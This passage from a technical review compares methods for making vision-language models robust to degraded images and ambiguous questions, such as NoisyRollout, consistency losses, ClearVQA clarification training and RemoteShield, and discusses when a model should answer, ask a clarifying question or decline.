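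Parikh and colleagues say their models show consistently smaller drops. This is broadly right for noise, but under strong blur the drop for Qwen2.5-VL on MMStar grows slightly, from 19.3 to 19.8 points. Small differences are uncertain. On MMMU, for example, LLaVA-1.5 with denoising scores higher under the strongest noise (37.3) than on clean images (36.2), which is most likely chance.

This experiment has an advantage over the RemoteShield tests. Training disturbs the model's internal vectors, while testing applies noise, blur, weather and digital effects to the pixels, so the model can't have learned to recognize the test degradations during training. Accuracy improves for all four types of degradation on 11 benchmarks, but none of these consists of satellite images.

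*Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops most of the visual tokens, for example three-quarters of them, while training an encoder for satellite and medical images. Its main tests are detecting and outlining objects, and good results on these don't show that a model's answers stay correct when fog obscures the image.

### Clean and distorted answers in one group

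*NoisyRollout* (2025) also uses GRPO for reinforcement learning, but each group of answers that GRPO compares includes some to the clean image and some to a distorted copy.

The mixture helps when the clean image is too easy. Suppose the model answers a clean image four times and is right every time. Every reward is 1, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. If it also answers a distorted copy four times and is right twice, the combined group has six right answers and two wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

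VisualDeltas also uses degraded images to produce mistakes that are useful for training, but it keeps one preferred and one rejected answer, while NoisyRollout uses the whole group of answers. A correct answer to a distorted image can also show a line of reasoning that doesn't depend on fine detail.

A model may give answers to a distorted image that it would rarely give to the clean one, and training on too many of these answers can become unstable. *NoisyRollout* therefore weakens the distortion as training goes on. According to the paper, the method adds no computation to training. It aims to improve visual reasoning, including on unfamiliar images, so agreement between answers to matched inputs is at most a side effect.

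### Penalizing different answers directly

None of the training methods so far compares a model's output for a clean input with its output for the perturbed version. A consistency loss does this explicitly:

loss = answer loss on both inputs + λ × D(p_clean, p_perturbed)

D measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are, and λ sets how much that matters. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the derivation of DPO. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2 on the clear photograph of the apron, but 0.4 and 0.6 in fog. Then

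D = 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.6) = 0.33

When the two distributions are identical, D is 0.

A consistency loss keeps narrowing the gap between the clean and perturbed inputs until the odds of the preferred answer are equal on both. RemoteShield's DPO loss on a shared pair, by contrast, can leave those odds 12 times as high on the clean input. The difference may be small in practice once the model is nearly certain on both inputs, because odds of 3,000 to 1 and 36,000 to 1 correspond to almost the same probability.

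The penalty needs no correct answers, so it can use unlabelled images. For the same reason, it is also low when the model gives the same wrong answer, such as "4", both times. It can also make the better output worse, for instance by making the model unsure on the clear image as well as the foggy one. Developers can prevent this by holding the probabilities for the clean input fixed, so that only those for the perturbed input change, but the model then learns to repeat its mistakes on the clean input when it sees the perturbed one.

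A fixed clean target also causes a problem when cloud hides two of the seven aircraft. The penalty then trains the model to be as confident in "7" as it is on a clear image, although only five aircraft are visible. DPO on a shared pair has the same problem. Min and colleagues' published variants don't include a consistency loss, so its effect on their data is unknown.

### Preparing for unfamiliar wording

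Training on four styles of question may teach a model those four styles and little else. *Prompt-Robust Vision-Language Models via Meta-Finetuning* (2026) builds the test for this into training, with one loop inside another. The inner loop adjusts the vectors of the prompt's tokens on one set of wordings. The outer loop then checks the adjusted vectors on wordings that the inner loop didn't use, and changes the starting point to improve that result. In simplified form:

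adjusted vectors = starting vectors − step × gradient of the loss on wordings A

training goal: a low loss on wordings B with the adjusted vectors

If A contains "a satellite photo of an airport" and B contains "an airport seen from above", vectors that fit only the first phrase do badly in the outer loop. This design suits models such as CLIP, which compare images with a set of short descriptions. Real questions about an image vary much more than these descriptions, and a learned set of prompt vectors can't supply the meaning of "small ac count".

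*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* describes a method that adapts a model's behaviour at test time, using equivalent versions of a single input, so that the model's answers to them agree. The method requires no training data and, according to the paper, no access to the model's internals.

For example, if three wordings of a question assign "7" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.53, and the model can answer "7" to all three. Averaging helps when errors differ between versions, but it won't correct a mistake that most of them share. As in the earlier result on masked objects, answers can agree far more often than they are right.

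Making several versions is also easier for questions than for images, because a program can reword a casual question in five ways, one of which may be clear, while any copy it makes of a foggy photograph will still be foggy. Each version requires at least one more run of the model.

### Learning to ask

With an underspecified question, agreement is the wrong goal. Jian and colleagues used their set of ambiguous questions, ClearVQA, to train LLaVA-1.5 to ask first. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to hold such a conversation, and DPO then teaches it when to do so. The preferred response depends on the question:

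| Question | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A clarifying question | A direct answer |
| Clear | The correct answer | An unnecessary clarifying question |

Unlike in RemoteShield, the preferred and rejected answers swap when the wording loses essential information, so the same DPO loss trains the model to treat the versions with and without that information differently.

In the test, GPT-4 plays a user who knows the intended question and replies only yes or no. After three failed attempts, the model has to answer directly. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rises from 31.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 36.2% after fine-tuning and 37.9% after DPO. The final model scores only 31.6% when it must answer at once, so the improvement comes from the exchange with the user. Replacing the conversation with a description of the image raises that score to 33.3%, so extra text about the image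 explains only a small part of the gain.

The trained model asks about 54% of the ambiguous questions, up from 45% before DPO. When it asks, the question really is ambiguous 94% of the time. GPT-4o asked almost as often as the model before DPO, but only 71% of its clarifying questions were justified. The trained model still guesses at nearly half of the ambiguous questions, then, but it seldom bothers a user who has been clear. (The 94% depends on the mix of questions in the test, and would be lower where ambiguous questions are rare.)

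Real users are harder to question than GPT-4 because they may not know exactly what they want or may give up after the first question. The training raised accuracy most on requests with misspellings, by 9.3 points, compared with 4.5 points on those with unclear intentions. A yes-or-no answer can confirm that "terier" means "terrier", but it gives little help with an open-ended request such as "what about this?"

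### Costs and fair comparisons

The table sets the image and feature methods beside RemoteShield. Changes on clean images are in percentage points.

| Method | Extra work per answer | Training material | Clean images | Degradations tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-R1 | Written reasoning | 10,000 questions with answers, damage labels and GPT-4o's reasoning | +0.8 to +2.5 | Random mixtures at three strengths, and R-Bench |
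| Robust-U1 | Restoring the image | 750,000 image pairs, plus Robust-R1's data | +1.1 to +4.1 | The same |
| Latent denoising | None | LLaVA's ordinary training data | Better on 15 to 18 of 18 tests | Noise, blur, weather and digital effects |
| RemoteShield | None | About 20,000 tasks with answers | +6.9 to +18.1 | Simulated fog, mostly at one strength, with reworded questions |

RemoteShield's clean gains look much larger partly because its tests closely resemble its training tasks. The other three methods were tested on general benchmarks.

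Robust-U1 is by far the slowest method, taking 55 seconds per answer compared with 1.8 for a standard model. A version that restores an image only when it detects damage takes 24.6 seconds and scores 70.8 on R-Bench instead of 74.0. Training took 2,144 GPU hours, nine-tenths of them for the first stage, and it requires a clean original for every degraded image. This is a serious obstacle for images with real cloud, since the ground may have changed by the next clear day. When Tang and colleagues used a caption instead of the clean image for comparison during reinforcement learning, the R-Bench score fell to 62.3.

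Few of the results allow a fair comparison with preference learning. The fairest is in the RemoteShield study, where supervised fine-tuning and DPO start from the same model and use the same tasks. In ClearVQA, DPO follows fine-tuning, so some of its benefit may come from the additional training. Latent denoising is compared with a carefully matched baseline, but one that uses ordinary fine-tuning. No published study seems to compare DPO on shared pairs, a consistency loss and latent denoising using the same starting model and data. Latent denoising and DPO could also be combined, since latent denoising acts on internal vectors and DPO acts on answers.

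### Answering, asking or declining

Consistency is the right goal while the image still contains the answer and the question still makes clear what the user wants. Once either is lost, the best response depends on whether the user has the missing information. A user who writes "how many?" knows whether they mean aircraft or trucks, so asking can help. A user with a cloudy satellite image probably doesn't know how many aircraft are under the cloud, so the model could ask for another image, or report that five aircraft are visible and that cloud covers part of the apron.

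The cost of a mistake also matters. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. Answering is then better than declining when

probability of being right > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. If the harm is four times the benefit, as it might be for someone who relies on the model to identify medicine, the threshold rises to 80%. This rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and degraded images can make that confidence unreliable.

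Ordinary accuracy gives a model no credit for declining a question it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose one model answers all of 100 foggy questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 70, gets 56 right and declines the rest. The first has higher accuracy but makes 40 mistakes, compared with 14 for the second. If a right answer scores 1, a mistake scores −1 and a declined question scores 0, the first model scores 20 and the second 42. CCA doesn't credit declining either, because it counts "7" in clear weather and "I can't tell" under cloud as a disagreement.

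Scoring of this kind also rewards lucky guesses. In one of Robust-U1's examples, the question is whether a left-turn arrow in a badly blurred photograph is green. The model writes that the arrow is hard to make out, infers from its position and shape that it isn't lit, and correctly answers "No". A driver would be better served by being told that the arrow is hard to make out. Restoration can make such guesses harder to notice, since an invented number on a sharp license plate looks like evidence.

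Robust-R1 comes closer to what a cautious model would need, because its output describes how badly the image is damaged. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it wrote the training examples, and every example leads to that answer. None of them concludes that the image is too poor to answer the question.

Simulated cloud would make such cases easy to produce. The program that draws the cloud can record which pixels it covers, and many satellite datasets have boxes around the objects. The preferred answer could therefore stay "7" in thin fog and change to a partial count or a request for another image when dense cloud covers some of the aircraft. The ClearVQA training shows that DPO can teach a model to change its response in this way when words are missing. None of the experiments described here applies this kind of training to images with missing parts.
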